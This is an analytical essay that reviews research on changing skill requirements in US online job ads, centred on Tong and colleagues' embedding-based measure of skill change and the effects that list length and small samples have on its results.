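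Besides the increase in education and experience requirements, Hershbein and Kahn found that ads in hard-hit areas became 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to ask for cognitive skills and for computer skills, an increase of 8% to 12%. Most of the change happened within occupations. According to data from a market research firm, companies in these areas also increased their use of personal computers relative to companies elsewhere, and this difference appeared only after the recession. Hershbein and Kahn then linked ads to firms and found that firms investing more in computers or other equipment were also more likely to raise their requirements.

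This is stronger evidence than a correlation with suitability scores, because it connects requirements to equipment that firms bought. It is still a correlation, though, since a firm with new managers or a new strategy might buy computers and hire more skilled staff without one causing the other. The study also compares areas, so it would miss a change that happened everywhere at once.

The results only partly support Steffen's account. Requirements rose markedly in clerical and sales jobs, where pay also grew slightly relative to other areas, but not in production jobs. Automation therefore seems to have changed requirements mostly in office jobs, many of them in the middle of the pay scale. The results give less reason to expect automation to cause large changes in the lowest-paid manual jobs.

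In a passage quoted in the Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, Hershbein and Kahn point out that if firms reorganize during recessions, many people's skills lose value at once. If the change were gradual, far fewer people would need retraining at any one time.

### Asking for more when workers are plentiful

Employers may also raise requirements in a recession because more qualified people apply for each job, so they can ask for a degree without waiting long to fill the position. In *Upskilling*, Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2020) tested this explanation with 36.2 million Burning Glass job ads from 2007, 2010 and 2012, checking whether requirements rose more in states where unemployment rose more. Average state unemployment rose from 4.4% to 9.1% between 2007 and 2010.

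Within the same occupation, each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with an increase of 0.64 percentage points in the share of ads requiring a bachelor's degree and 0.84 points in the share requiring at least four years of experience. When Modestino and colleagues compared ads for the same job title at the same firm in the same state, the results were similar, at about 0.5 points for both requirements, so the increase was not just a result of different firms advertising.

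Unemployment might still have risen most in places where firms were also adopting new technology. To rule this out, Modestino and colleagues used the withdrawal of US troops from Iraq and Afghanistan, which added 200,000 to 300,000 veterans to the civilian labour force each year from 2010 to 2012 for reasons unrelated to employers' technology. They predicted where these veterans would look for jobs using two facts: veterans tend to enter certain occupations, such as police work and aircraft maintenance, and they often return to the state where they were born. An increase of one standard deviation in the supply of veterans raised the share of ads requiring a degree and the share requiring four years' experience by about 1.6 percentage points each. Modestino and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not apply to occupations that few veterans enter.

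They estimate that the greater supply of workers explains 18% of the increase in education requirements between 2007 and 2010 and 25% of the increase in experience requirements. Other causes, including technology, would then explain most of the increase. Hershbein and Kahn had argued that opportunistic hiring was not the main cause, partly because the firms that raised requirements early were the ones that kept them high. The two explanations are compatible if firms kept the requirements that suited their new equipment and dropped those they had added only because applicants were plentiful.

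This study has less evidence that employers lower requirements when workers become scarce. The share of ads requiring a degree fell as the recovery continued, but it was still slightly higher in 2012 than in 2010. Among ads that named the employer, the share requiring four years' experience fell from 22.6% to 21.3% over those two years. Modestino and colleagues cite their separate 2016 study for more evidence that requirements fell during the recovery.

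If employers ask for more skills when skilled people are out of work, the choice of years affects Steffen's result. Unemployment was above 9% in 2010 and about 4% in 2018, so some of the change Steffen measured may be employers dropping requests they had added in the recession. This would affect low- and medium-wage jobs most, because jobs that already require a degree leave less room for an increase. The same pay pattern could then appear without any automation. Deming and Noray's comparison of 2007 with 2019 is less vulnerable to this problem, because unemployment was low in both years.

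It is unclear how much this effect changes Steffen's scores. Modestino and colleagues measured degrees and years of experience, whereas Steffen measured the mix of skills, and employers may adjust one more readily than the other. Hershbein and Kahn found that most of the added requirements remained in 2015, which suggests the effect is modest. Repeating Steffen's calculation with 2007 as the starting year would test this directly.

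## Measuring the distance between old and new skills: food batchmakers and programmers

In Steffen's clusters, two skills are either the same or entirely different. Tong and colleagues instead measured how far apart skills are. They applied their measure to 167 million Lightcast job ads from 2010 to 2018, using the company's list of 15,182 skills, and published the results in December 2025. By this measure, the skills required of food batchmakers changed more than those required of computer programmers, the reverse of what Deming and Noray's sum shows.

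### How a model learns which skills are alike

Tong and colleagues used word2vec, a method that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013 for finding words with similar meanings by comparing the words that appear near them. "Coffee" and "tea", for example, both often appear near "cup" and "drink". The method also works for job ads if researchers treat each skill as a word and each ad as a document. *Skill2vec* (Le, Vo and Dang, 2017) took this approach to help recruiters in information technology, who often could not tell whether one skill on a résumé could reasonably substitute for another.

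The model starts by giving every skill a random list of numbers. For each skill in an ad, it uses the skill's numbers to predict which other skills are in the ad, then adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. After millions of ads, skills that appear alongside similar skills have similar numbers. A skill's final list of numbers is its skill embedding. In Tong and colleagues' model, each list has 200 numbers, which have no individual meaning and are useful only for comparing one skill with another.

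The model can place two skills close together even if employers rarely request both in the same ad. A publisher that uses one page-layout program has little reason to ask for a competing one, but ads for either are likely to mention graphic design, so the model places the two programs near each other. Tong and colleagues call this an indirect co-occurrence. It affects the distances less than a direct co-occurrence, where both skills appear in the same ad.

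The researcher chooses how many numbers represent each skill. *Practical Skills Demand Forecasting via Representation Learning of Temporal Dynamics* (2022) describes the same kind of model, trained on the same company's ads from 2010 to 2019, with only 30 numbers per skill. A longer list can capture finer distinctions but needs more data. Embeddings are also less reliable for skills that appear in few ads, because the model has few examples to learn from. This is a bigger problem for occupations whose employers seldom advertise online.

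### Comparing two lists of numbers

Mathematicians call a list of numbers like this a vector, and a short one is easy to draw as an arrow. The vector (3, 4) is an arrow that goes 3 steps to the right and 4 steps up. By Pythagoras's theorem, its length is 5, the square root of 3² + 4². Cosine similarity, which Steffen also used, measures whether two arrows point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. To calculate it, multiply the first numbers of the two vectors together, do the same with the second numbers, add up the results and divide by both lengths:

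Similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96

These two arrows point in almost the same direction. Arrows in exactly the same direction have a similarity of 1, arrows at right angles have 0, and arrows in opposite directions have −1. The arithmetic is the same for vectors with 200 numbers.

Any two of Steffen's clusters are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, but skill embeddings can have any similarity between −1 and 1. For example, two programming languages might have a similarity of 0.9, and a programming language and food preparation might have 0.1.

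### The position of an occupation

Tong and colleagues calculated a vector for each occupation in 2010 by averaging the vectors of its core skills, the 5% that employers requested most often. If an occupation had two core skills with the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), its own vector would be (3.5, 3.5). They did the same for 2018 and compared the two results:

Skill change = 1 − similarity of the 2010 and 2018 averages

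The published article describes this as one minus the cosine *distance*, but that must be a mistake, because it would give the highest scores to the occupations that changed least. Scores for the 721 occupations range from 0.002 to 0.340, with a median of 0.027.

Each skill has a single vector for the whole period, so an occupation's score depends entirely on which skills join or leave its core list. If accountants use a spreadsheet program very differently in 2018 but employers still call it by the same name, the score does not change. All core skills have equal weight, however many ads mention them. A small change in the number of requests can move a skill across the 5% cutoff, which can change the average a lot when the list is short. Tong and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with all skills, weighted by how often employers requested them, and still found that lower-skilled occupations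 changed more.

### Batchmakers and programmers

By Deming and Noray's method, programmers scored 7.453 between 2010 and 2018 and food batchmakers scored 2.708, so programmers' skills changed 2.8 times as much. Measured by the distance between old and new skills, batchmakers scored 0.082 and programmers 0.017, so batchmakers' skills changed 4.8 times as much.

Tong and colleagues' score for programmers, 7.453, is much higher than the 4.44 in Deming's appendix. They covered different years and a different set of ads, and their figure may leave out Deming and Noray's adjustment for ads that grew longer. When they applied the original measure to 2007 and 2019, they reproduced the published scores fairly well, with a correlation of 0.87.

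The article also states that batchmakers changed 144% more than programmers, but its own scores of 0.082 and 0.017 put the difference at about 380%. The 144% figure seems to come from a different calculation in an earlier draft. *Low-skilled Occupations Face the Highest Upskilling Pressure* (Tong, Wu and Evans, 2021) estimated how much each new or dropped skill contributed to an occupation's score by removing one skill at a time and recording how much the score changed. These contributions add up to 0.066 for batchmakers and 0.027 for programmers, a difference of 144%. They don't add up to the actual scores because the effect of removing one skill depends on which others remain.

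Tong and colleagues attribute the reversal to the kinds of skills employers added. Programmers had many new core skills in 2018, but most were close to skills already on the 2010 list, such as another programming language. Batchmakers had far fewer new core skills, but these were typically further from anything on the old list. The main example is database administration.

That example is surprising, since few food factories are likely to expect the people who mix ingredients to run a database. Some of the ads may have asked only for someone to enter production records, or may have been for other jobs and given the wrong occupation code. Even so, a batchmaker who had never used a computer at work would have had to learn something unfamiliar.

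### A job with four skills and a job with forty

The reversal has a second cause, unrelated to how similar the skills are. A hypothetical example, not taken from these studies, illustrates it. Job A has 4 core skills and employers replace 1 of them, while job B has 40 and employers replace 6. Every ad lists all of the job's core skills. The table gives the scores under different assumptions about how similar the skills are.

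| | Job A: 1 of 4 replaced | Job B: 6 of 40 replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Deming and Noray's sum | 2 | 12 |
| Distance, all skills unrelated | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Distance, each new skill has similarity 0.9 to the one it replaces | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Distance, every skill has similarity 0.5 to every other | 0.05 | 0.004 |

Job B changes six times as much as Job A by Deming and Noray's sum. If all the skills are unrelated, with a similarity of 0, the distance is the share of the list that employers replaced, as with Steffen's measure. That share is 0.25 for Job A and 0.15 for Job B, so Job A now changes more. The new skills are equally unfamiliar in both jobs, but one new skill moves an average of 4 skills much further than an average of 40.

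Similarity between old and new skills can widen the gap between the two jobs. Suppose Job B's new skills have a similarity of 0.9 to the ones they replace, while Job A's new skill is still unrelated to anything its workers know. Job B's distance falls to 0.015 and Job A's stays at 0.25, about 17 times as much. Tong and colleagues describe this contrast between programmers and batchmakers. But if Job A's new skill were equally similar to the old one, its distance would be 0.025, still higher than Job B's.

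The assumption in the last row of the table may be more realistic, because the skills in one occupation are usually related. Most of a programmer's skills involve software, for example. If every skill in each job has a similarity of 0.5 to every other, the new skills are just as familiar to Job B's workers as to Job A's. Yet Job A's score is about 14 times Job B's, because the average of a long list of related skills hardly moves when a few of them change.

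Batchmakers scored 4.8 times as high as programmers. A difference in list length could produce a gap that large even if both groups' new skills were equally similar to their old ones. The published scores do not show how much of the gap comes from list length and how much from similarity.

The averaging is a reasonable way to measure how far an occupation has turned into a different kind of job, since losing one skill changes the character of a job with four skills more than that of a job with many. The score is a worse guide to how much workers have to learn. If all the skills are unrelated, Job B's workers must learn six new skills and Job A's only one, but Job B has the lower score. The score also counts skills that employers drop. If Job A lost one of four unrelated skills and gained none, it would score 0.13, even though its workers would have nothing new to learn.

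### Two checks on the averaging

Tong and colleagues considered a version of this problem in which two occupations add the same number of very unfamiliar skills, but the higher-skilled one also adds many familiar skills. The familiar skills would lower its average, so it would seem to have changed less even though its workers had more to learn.

To test for this, Tong and colleagues took each new core skill in 2018 and found the closest core skill from 2010. The distance between the two roughly measures how far a worker would have to go to learn the new skill. They then scored each occupation by its largest such distance instead of its average. Lower-skilled occupations still changed more. According to the draft, however, an occupation's number of core skills explained only 2.5% of the variation in the largest distance. It explained 49% of the variation in the 95th-percentile distance, which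 they used to reduce the influence of extreme cases.

The two results differ partly because list length affects them differently. An occupation that adds many skills has more chances to add a very unfamiliar one, which raises its largest distance. But a new skill is also more likely to have a close match in a long list of old skills, which lowers the distances for occupations with long lists. The second effect may reflect a real advantage, because people who know more are more likely to know something that helps them learn the next skill. Either way, the test removes the dilution that Tong and colleagues were worried about, and the ranking still holds.

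Tong and colleagues also tried a version of Deming and Noray's sum with groups of skills instead of individual ones. An algorithm sorted the skills into six groups, such as programming, health and medical care, and clerical and administrative skills. They then calculated the share of each occupation's skills in each group and added up the changes in these shares. Batchmakers' skills again changed more than programmers' skills, and across occupations the scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the main measure.

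Tong and colleagues describe this version as formally equivalent to the original sum, but the original sum has a higher maximum for occupations whose ads list more skills. The grouped version divides by the occupation's total number of skills, so no occupation can score more than 2. Because it both groups similar skills and removes the advantage of long lists, we can't tell from it which change reversed the ranking.

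### Comparing the distances with job moves

The distances can guide retraining only if they reflect something about workers as well as job ads. Tong and colleagues tested this with the 2018 Current Population Survey, a US government household survey in which people reported their current occupation and the one they had a year earlier. For 1,956 pairs of occupations, they compared how similar the two occupations were with how many people had moved between them.

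People moved more often between occupations that required similar skills. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Large occupations exchange more workers because of their size, so Tong and colleagues also predicted moves using only the number of people employed in each pair of occupations. This explained 6% of the variation in moves, and adding skill similarity raised it to 14%. Skill distance therefore helps predict which occupations workers move between, but most of the variation has other causes, probably including pay, location and licensing rules.

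Dupuy, Raux and Signorelli (2026) give some further support in *Digitalization, Change in Skill Distance Between Occupations and Occupational Mobility*. They combined online job ads with employment records and found that, as jobs became more digital in the 2010s, skill distances shrank between some occupations and grew between others, and workers moved more often between some occupations. This kind of evidence is stronger than a comparison within one year because it connects changes in skill distance to changes in workers' moves.

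Both studies concern the distance between two occupations, whereas Tong and colleagues' main results concern how much a single occupation's skills changed over eight years. The two kinds of change could differ, because someone who leaves waiting tables for bartending chose the new job from those available, and probably picked one that suited their skills. A batchmaker whose employer starts to ask for computer skills did not choose the change, and the survey has no information on how hard they found it.

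### Comparing the distances with other maps of skills

The model learned from online ads, so the occupations that advertise most might distort its distances. Tong and colleagues therefore compared them with *Labor Space* (Kim, Ahn and Park, 2023), a map of the labour market built mainly from other kinds of text. Kim, Ahn and Park took BERT, a language model trained on general writing, and trained it further on descriptions of industries, occupations, skills and firms to place all four on one map. Some of the descriptions came from O*NET and its European counterpart, ESCO. Tong and colleagues found that relative distances between skills, and between occupations, were consistent on the two maps.

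This makes it less likely that gaps in online advertising explain the distances. It is weaker evidence about how hard the new skills are to learn, because both maps come from text about jobs, and knowing one skill used in a job doesn't always make the others easy to learn.

Labor economists have long used a simpler method, factor analysis, which reduces many job characteristics to a few broad dimensions. Its distances between occupations agreed strongly with the embedding distances, so the general pattern does not depend on word2vec. The two methods predicted job moves about equally well, though the embeddings explained moderately more of the variation. Tong and colleagues prefer embeddings because factor analysis cannot measure the distance between two skills in the same broad category, such as two programming languages.

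According to *Beyond Job Titles* (2026), Colombo and colleagues trained embeddings on 4.5 million ads in 28 languages and found that the choice of model affected how occupational skills grouped together. Most of the skill-change scores are small, and half are below 0.027, so a different model could change the order of many occupations without changing the overall pattern much.

### Distance and years of schooling

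Cosine distance is the same in both directions. A batchmaker who learns database administration covers the same distance as a database administrator who learns batchmaking, although one of them probably needs longer. To connect distance to how hard skills are to learn, Tong and colleagues needed evidence from outside the model, and in the draft they used the education requirements in job ads.

They took a random 10% of the 2010 ads and looked for pairs in the same occupation where one ad listed all the skills in the other plus some extra ones. For each occupation, they found the number of extra skills that most often accompanied a higher education requirement. They then kept the pairs within one of that number, whether or not the longer ad required more education, which left about 6.6 million pairs. They used these to test whether a greater distance between the two ads went with a greater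 difference in the years of education required.

One pair of ads was for administrative assistants. Both listed communication skills and Microsoft Office, but the more senior job also involved newsletters, direct mail and customer management software. The distance between the two ads was 0.17, and the senior job required 16 years of education instead of 14. In another pair, the distance was 0.15, and a nursing job specializing in interventional radiology, which uses medical imaging to guide treatment, required two more years of education than a general nursing job.

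These examples are not typical. When Tong and colleagues averaged the pairs within each occupation, each extra unit of distance was associated with about 1.84 more years of schooling. At that rate, the distance between the two administrative jobs would predict about four extra months of schooling rather than two years. The correlation was weak, at 0.15, so distance explained only 2% of the variation in schooling. Across individual pairs of ads, the estimate was 0.74 years per unit, and distance explained 0.2% of the variation. The relationship was positive in all six other random samples, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

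Every occupation moved far less than one unit between 2010 and 2018. The batchmakers' score of 0.082 corresponds to about 0.15 years of schooling and the programmers' score of 0.017 to about 0.03 years, a difference of about six weeks. The occupation that changed most had a score of 0.340, which corresponds to less than eight months of schooling. These conversions assume that a difference between two ads in 2010 is equivalent to a change in one occupation over eight years, which nobody has tested.

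Tong and colleagues chose the pairs in a way that gives more weight to cases where education requirements differ, which makes a relationship easier to find. They did this because there are only a few degree levels, and many extra skills do not require another degree. Only about half of the ads in their data state an education requirement. Seniority may also explain the relationship, if employers ask for both a degree and specialized software in senior jobs but the degree does not teach the software.

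Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only formal schooling, so it also omits the training batchmakers would most likely receive, such as a short course or a few weeks of practice with a colleague. They also point out that a data analyst who moves from a media company to a biotechnology company may need a different degree rather than a longer one, which a count of years would miss.

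*Who Bears the Burden of Technological Change*, a University of Chicago summary of the research, nevertheless describes the distances as matching the amount of training required to learn a new skill. The evidence shows only that workers move somewhat more often between occupations that are close together, and that larger distances between ads go with slightly more schooling on average. For a particular occupation such as food batchmaking, the distance is a poor estimate of how long retraining would take.

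## Skill count, pay and education compared in the same data

Tong and colleagues chose food batchmakers and computer programmers to illustrate a contrast, but they also calculated skill change between 2010 and 2018 for all 721 occupations. They compared this change with three measures of skill level: skill count, pay and required education. The ads, the years and the measure of skill change are the same in each comparison, so any difference between the results comes from the measure of skill level. Lower-skilled occupations changed more by all three measures, but the relationship is strong only for skill count, which also affects the calculation of skill change.

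### Three correlations

A correlation of −1 would mean that skill change falls in a perfectly straight line as skill level rises, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Tong and colleagues used the logarithms of skill count and pay, so that a doubling counts the same at any point on the scale. The table gives their correlations, with 95% confidence intervals, and the share of the variation in skill change that each measure of skill level explains.

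| Yardstick | Correlation with skill change | Variation explained, all occupations equal | Variation explained, weighted by number of ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill count | −0.66 (−0.71 to −0.62) | 44% | 30% |
| Pay | −0.13 (−0.20 to −0.05) | 2% | 3.7% |
| Required education | −0.18 (−0.25 to −0.11) | 3% | 3.5% |

The article gives the education correlation as both −0.19 and −0.18, and the confidence interval fits −0.18 better. The middle column shows each correlation squared. The last column comes from separate regressions that give more weight to occupations with more ads.

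All three correlations are negative and statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But with 721 occupations, even a weak relationship would be significant. Pay and education each explain less than 4% of the variation in skill change.

### What the sizes mean for one occupation

Of two occupations picked at random, the lower-skilled one would have changed more about 73% of the time if skill level is measured by skill count, 56% if measured by education and 54% if measured by pay, compared with 50% by chance. These percentages are rough because they assume that skill level and skill change both follow a bell curve, but a few occupations have very high scores and most have low ones. They still show that pay is a poor predictor of how much an occupation's skills changed.

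The regressions suggest the same. The predicted score is about 0.008 lower for an occupation with twice as many core skills as another, and about 0.004 lower for one that pays twice as much. Four more years of required schooling make roughly the same difference as doubling pay. For comparison, the median score is 0.027, and the gap between batchmakers and programmers is 0.065.

Errors in the pay data would weaken the measured relationship between pay and skill change only slightly. Only 17% of the ads list a salary, according to Tong and colleagues' draft, and the average pay in the ads has a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with official figures. If the official figures are accurate, correcting for the errors would change the correlation between pay and skill change from −0.13 to about −0.15.

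The weak result for pay agrees with Steffen's regressions, in which pay made little difference to skill change. Steffen's plot and Tong and colleagues' correlation do show lower-paid occupations changing more. Both results fit a small difference between low-paid and high-paid jobs and wide variation among jobs with the same pay.

### Graduate degrees and job zones

Skills changed most in occupations that require a high school diploma or an associate's degree, and least in those that require a bachelor's degree. They changed more in occupations that require a master's degree or doctorate than in the bachelor's group, but still much less than in occupations that require an associate's degree or less.

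This bend in the pattern is one reason the education correlation is so small. A correlation measures how closely the data follow a straight line, so the higher scores of graduate occupations bring it closer to zero.

Graduate occupations may have changed more because much of the work is research or specialized practice, where methods change quickly. Alternatively, the official classification may have inflated their scores. It has separate codes for college teachers of different subjects, for example, and some of these occupations have few ads. Scores based on few ads tend to be too high, as explained below.

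Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked occupations by O*NET job zone. The five zones run from little or no preparation in zone 1 to extensive preparation in zone 5. Average skill change fell from zone 1 to zone 4 and was higher in zone 5 than in zone 4. (A figure caption in the draft has skill change rising from zone 1 to zone 4, which contradicts the text and must be a slip.)

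The job zones are a useful check because they count apprenticeships and experience as well as schooling. They come from O*NET rather than the ads, so an occupation cannot be in a lower zone just because its employers write short ads.

### Broad occupation groups

Tong and colleagues sorted the 721 occupations into 22 broad groups and ranked the groups by median skill change. The groups that changed most were farming, fishing and forestry; construction and extraction; and transportation and material moving. The groups that changed least were management; business and financial operations; and computer and mathematical occupations.

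This is almost the reverse of Deming and Noray's ranking. By their sum, computer occupations changed most and motor vehicle operators least. The reversal for batchmakers and programmers is therefore part of a wider pattern.

Some groups at the top of Tong and colleagues' ranking, such as construction and extraction, are poorly represented in online ads. The farming, fishing and forestry group includes logging, where Steffen found a surprisingly large change that may have come from a few unusual ads.

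### How skill count enters the score

The strong relationship with skill count needs a closer look because skill count is used to measure skill level and also influences an occupation's score. The score depends on the average of the occupation's core skills, and replacing one skill shifts that average more when there are 4 skills than when there are 40.

A simplified case shows how large this influence could be. Suppose an occupation has k core skills, employers replace a share f of them, and any two different skills, old or new, have the same similarity s. To compare the two years' averages, pair every 2010 skill with every 2018 skill. A skill that employers kept has a similarity of 1 with itself, and every other pair has a similarity of s. The calculation reduces to:

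Skill change = f × (1 − s) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × s)

If s is 0, the score is f, the share of the list that employers replaced, and the length of the list has no effect. If s is above 0, the score falls as k grows, even though employers replace the same share of every list with equally familiar skills.

The next table compares this arithmetic with the scores that Tong and colleagues' regression predicts. In the two hypothetical columns, occupations differ only in the number of core skills.

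| Core skills | Predicted by the regression | Hypothetical: 6% replaced, similarity 0.02 | Hypothetical: 25% replaced, similarity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| 40 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| 80 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.007 |

The numbers in the first hypothetical column were chosen to match the regression closely. The skills low-skilled workers face in that column are no less familiar than anyone else's, yet the scores fall just as they do in the real data. But the column uses a similarity of 0.02, which is very low for skills in the same occupation. With a more plausible figure such as 0.3, the arithmetic alone produces a much steeper fall than the regression. If that figure is right, occupations with long lists must have replaced a larger share of their skills, or replaced them with less familiar ones, to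 score as high as they did.

Under this formula, a strong negative correlation between skill count and skill change would appear even if batchmakers and programmers faced equally unfamiliar skills. The correlation of −0.66 is therefore weak evidence about how much workers have to learn. Real occupations differ in many ways that the formula ignores, so it can't show that the finding is wrong.

The skill change score does not use pay or education directly, which makes their correlations with it more trustworthy as well as smaller. But they could still reflect the effect of skill count if jobs with higher pay or education have longer skill lists. If pay had a correlation of 0.2 with skill count and no other link to skill change, its correlation with skill change would be −0.13, which is what Tong and colleagues found. Education would need a correlation of about 0.27 with skill count to match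 their result. A regression that included both skill count and pay would help to separate their effects, but the regressions in the article and the draft include only one measure of skill level at a time.

### Occupations with few ads

A small number of ads can also make skills appear to change when they haven't. Tong and colleagues included every occupation with at least 100 ads a year. Suppose an occupation has exactly 100, each listing nine skills, the average in Deming and Noray's data. If these 900 mentions cover 200 different skills, the core list has 10. The tenth most common skill might appear in 15 ads and the eleventh in 14, so two employers who worded their ads differently could change the list. Two random sets of 100 ads from the same month would probably produce different lists, and therefore a skill change above zero, even if no employer had changed anything. An occupation with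 100,000 ads has hardly any of this noise.

Noise does not cancel out in a distance, because a distance can't be negative. Errors in either direction push the two averages apart. Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*, worked out the size of the effect for the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors:

Expected squared distance = true squared distance + sum of the variances of the differences

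The variances measure how much each number in the comparison would vary from one sample to another. Their sum is positive unless the researcher knows both vectors exactly, so the measured distance is too large on average, and the excess grows as the amount of data shrinks. Cosine similarity has the same kind of bias, but its size is harder to express as a formula and correct.

Green and colleagues tested this on Twitter posts. They divided users at random into two groups and compared how the groups used the word "children". Because the division was random, the true difference was zero, but they still measured a difference. It was larger when the groups were very unequal in size, since the smaller group's vector was then less certain. As the sample grew from 200 posts to 10,000, the measured differences shrank, but the difference between unequal groups remained larger than the difference between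 equal groups by about the same proportion. A bigger dataset therefore does not guarantee a fair ranking if some of the items ranked have much less data than others.

A similar problem arises in studies of political speech. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, measured how easily a listener could tell a US politician's party from a single phrase. They found that standard methods are severely biased when speakers can choose from a very large number of phrases and the data are limited. After they corrected for this bias, partisanship was low and fairly constant for more than a century before it rose sharply in the early 1990s. Job ads have the same structure, with more than 15,000 possible skills but only a few hundred mentions in some occupations.

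None of these researchers examined job ads, so the size of the bias in Tong and colleagues' scores is unknown, but its direction is easier to predict. An occupation with few ads tends to have a short skill list, because fewer employers have contributed to it, and an inflated score. Together, these make occupations with low skill counts appear to change more.

The same bias could also explain a pattern in the draft. Tong and colleagues found that average year-to-year skill change between 2010 and 2018 had a correlation of 0.95 with the unemployment rate. They suggest that employers relaxed their demands as workers became scarce. But online advertising grew over the same years, which would have reduced the noise and made the scores fall anyway. Comparing equal numbers of ads from every year would separate the two explanations.

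### Checks for noise

Tong and colleagues' several tests of their results deal better with noise than with the effect of list length. Weighting the regressions by the number of ads reduces the influence of occupations with few ads. Skill count then explains 30% of the variation, down from the 44% implied by the plain correlation. A drop would be expected if noise produced some of the relationship, but the weighting also changes which jobs dominate the result. Pay explains slightly more than before, so noise in occupations with few ads probably doesn't explain the pay result.

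They also considered occupations in which a few employers place most of the ads, because one company rewriting its standard ad could change the whole occupation's score. To measure this concentration, they squared each employer's share of the ads for an occupation in a local area and added up the squares. The result, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is 1 if a single employer places all the ads and 0.1 if ten employers place equal numbers.

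Occupations with more concentrated hiring changed more. Controlling for concentration only slightly reduced the estimated effects of skill count (from −0.048 to −0.042) and pay (from −0.030 to −0.026), so the pattern does not come only from occupations with a few dominant employers. (These estimates are larger than those in the article because they come from a different dataset, which divides each occupation's ads by size of employer and size of local market.) But concentration predicted change better than pay did. Pay alone explained 3% of the variation in this dataset, and the two together explained 19%.

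Another check replaced the core skills with all skills, weighted by how often employers requested them, which removes the arbitrary 5% cutoff. Occupations with more skills still changed less, but the estimated effect of skill count shrank from −0.042 to −0.023, and the share of variation explained fell from 35% to 22%. Using the top 50% or 75% of skills gave almost the same results. The datasets for these tests differ slightly in size, so part of the drop may come from the difference in data. The draft reports this check only for skill count, so it is unclear whether pay or education would still predict skill change.

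Weighting skills by frequency does not remove the effect of list length either. In jobs where a few skills make up most of the requests, as Steffen found for lumberjacks, a change in one common skill still moves the average much more than it does in other jobs.

### Checks for list length

The check on the largest single transition comes closest to answering the objection about averaging, because it scores an occupation by the largest distance between a new core skill and the nearest old one, rather than by an average. The draft gives results for all three measures of skill level, and also for the 95th and 90th percentile distances.

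| Measure of skill change | Explained by skill count | Explained by pay | Explained by education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the average of core skills | 30% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Largest single distance | 2.5% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Distance at the 95th percentile | 49% | 8% | 7% |
| Distance at the 90th percentile | 54% | 11% | 9% |

Lower-skilled occupations changed more in every row. In the row for the largest distance, however, skill count no longer explains much more than pay or education, and all three explain very little.

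The length of an occupation's skill list also affects these measures. An occupation with a long list is more likely to add at least one very unfamiliar skill, and the percentiles mostly correct for this. But a new skill is also more likely to closely match an old one when there are many old skills, and the percentiles do not correct for that. This second effect probably explains much of the jump to around 50% for skill count.

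The results for pay and education hold without any averaging, and at the lower percentiles they are two to three times as large as in the main analysis. They are the study's best evidence that low-paid workers face less familiar new skills. Even in this test, pay accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, and some of that may still come through skill count.

The version with six skill groups does not answer the objection, because short lists raise its scores too. Replacing one skill in a list of 4 can shift a group's share by 25 percentage points, compared with 2.5 in a list of 40. The close agreement between this version and the main measure is therefore less reassuring than it seems. The draft applies this version to batchmakers and programmers but does not test it against pay or education.

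Two further tests would be more decisive. The first would give every occupation a core list of the same length, such as its 20 most requested skills, so that replacing one skill would have a similar effect everywhere. The second would measure noise by splitting each occupation's ads from one year into two random halves and calculating the skill change between them, which should be zero. Tong and colleagues have published their embeddings and each occupation's yearly skill totals, which should be enough for the first test. The second requires the ads themselves, which Lightcast licenses.

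### Evidence from other researchers

*When jobs change* (2026), an article in the *British Journal of Industrial Relations*, used about 70 million online job ads from the European Union, Norway and the United Kingdom to measure skill change between 2019 and 2023. STEM occupations changed most and lower-skilled manual jobs least, as in Deming and Noray's results. The article covers a different continent and a period that includes the pandemic, so it does not directly contradict Tong and colleagues, but it makes their ranking harder to treat as a general rule.

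*No Longer Qualified?*, a study on the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's website, is closer in place and time. It tracked demand for bachelor's degrees and software skills in 159 million US job ads from 2007 to 2017. Demand rose persistently in high-skill occupations, but only temporarily or not at all in middle-skill and low-skill ones. This fits poorly with the idea that new software requirements, like the batchmakers' database administration, were spreading widely through low-skilled jobs. Both studies could still be right, since a small increase in requests for software skills may be enough to put one unfamiliar skill on a short core list.

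Job ads from six Asia-Pacific economies give some support to Tong and colleagues. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that demand for digital skills in these ads grew between 2019 and 2024 mainly in occupations that had previously required few of them. The biggest increases were in fields such as sports, education and construction, while technology jobs remained the most digital overall. Part of this may also be arithmetic, because an occupation where nearly every ad already asks for digital skills has little room for an increase.

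### From "highest" to "greater"

The draft was titled *Low-skilled Occupations Face the Highest Upskilling Pressure*, and the published article is titled *Lower-skilled occupations face greater upskilling pressure in U.S. job ads*. The new title replaces the superlative with a comparison and limits the claim to U.S. job ads.

Tong and colleagues softened other passages too. In the draft, the new skills that low-skilled workers must learn are "much more different" from their old ones and "require more time, expense, and effort in retraining". In the article, the skills are "more different" and "likely require" more of all three. The University of Chicago's summary of the published research is closer to the older title, placing "the greatest skill change" in low-paid jobs that require few skills and little schooling.

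The published title's "greater" fits the data better than "highest", which suggests that a low skill level is enough to place an occupation among those that changed most. "Highest" fairly describes the averages for occupations with few core skills, but it is misleading for pay and education, which predict an occupation's score only slightly better than chance. "Greater" is accurate on average for all three measures, though "slightly greater" would be more accurate for pay and education.

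## Small employers, small labour markets and groups of workers

The scores so far treat each occupation as the same job nationwide, but a bookkeeper at a family firm in a small town may face different demands from one at a bank in Chicago. Tong and colleagues therefore split the ads by the size of the employer and of the local labour market, and then estimated which groups of workers face the most re-skilling pressure.

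### Separating large from small

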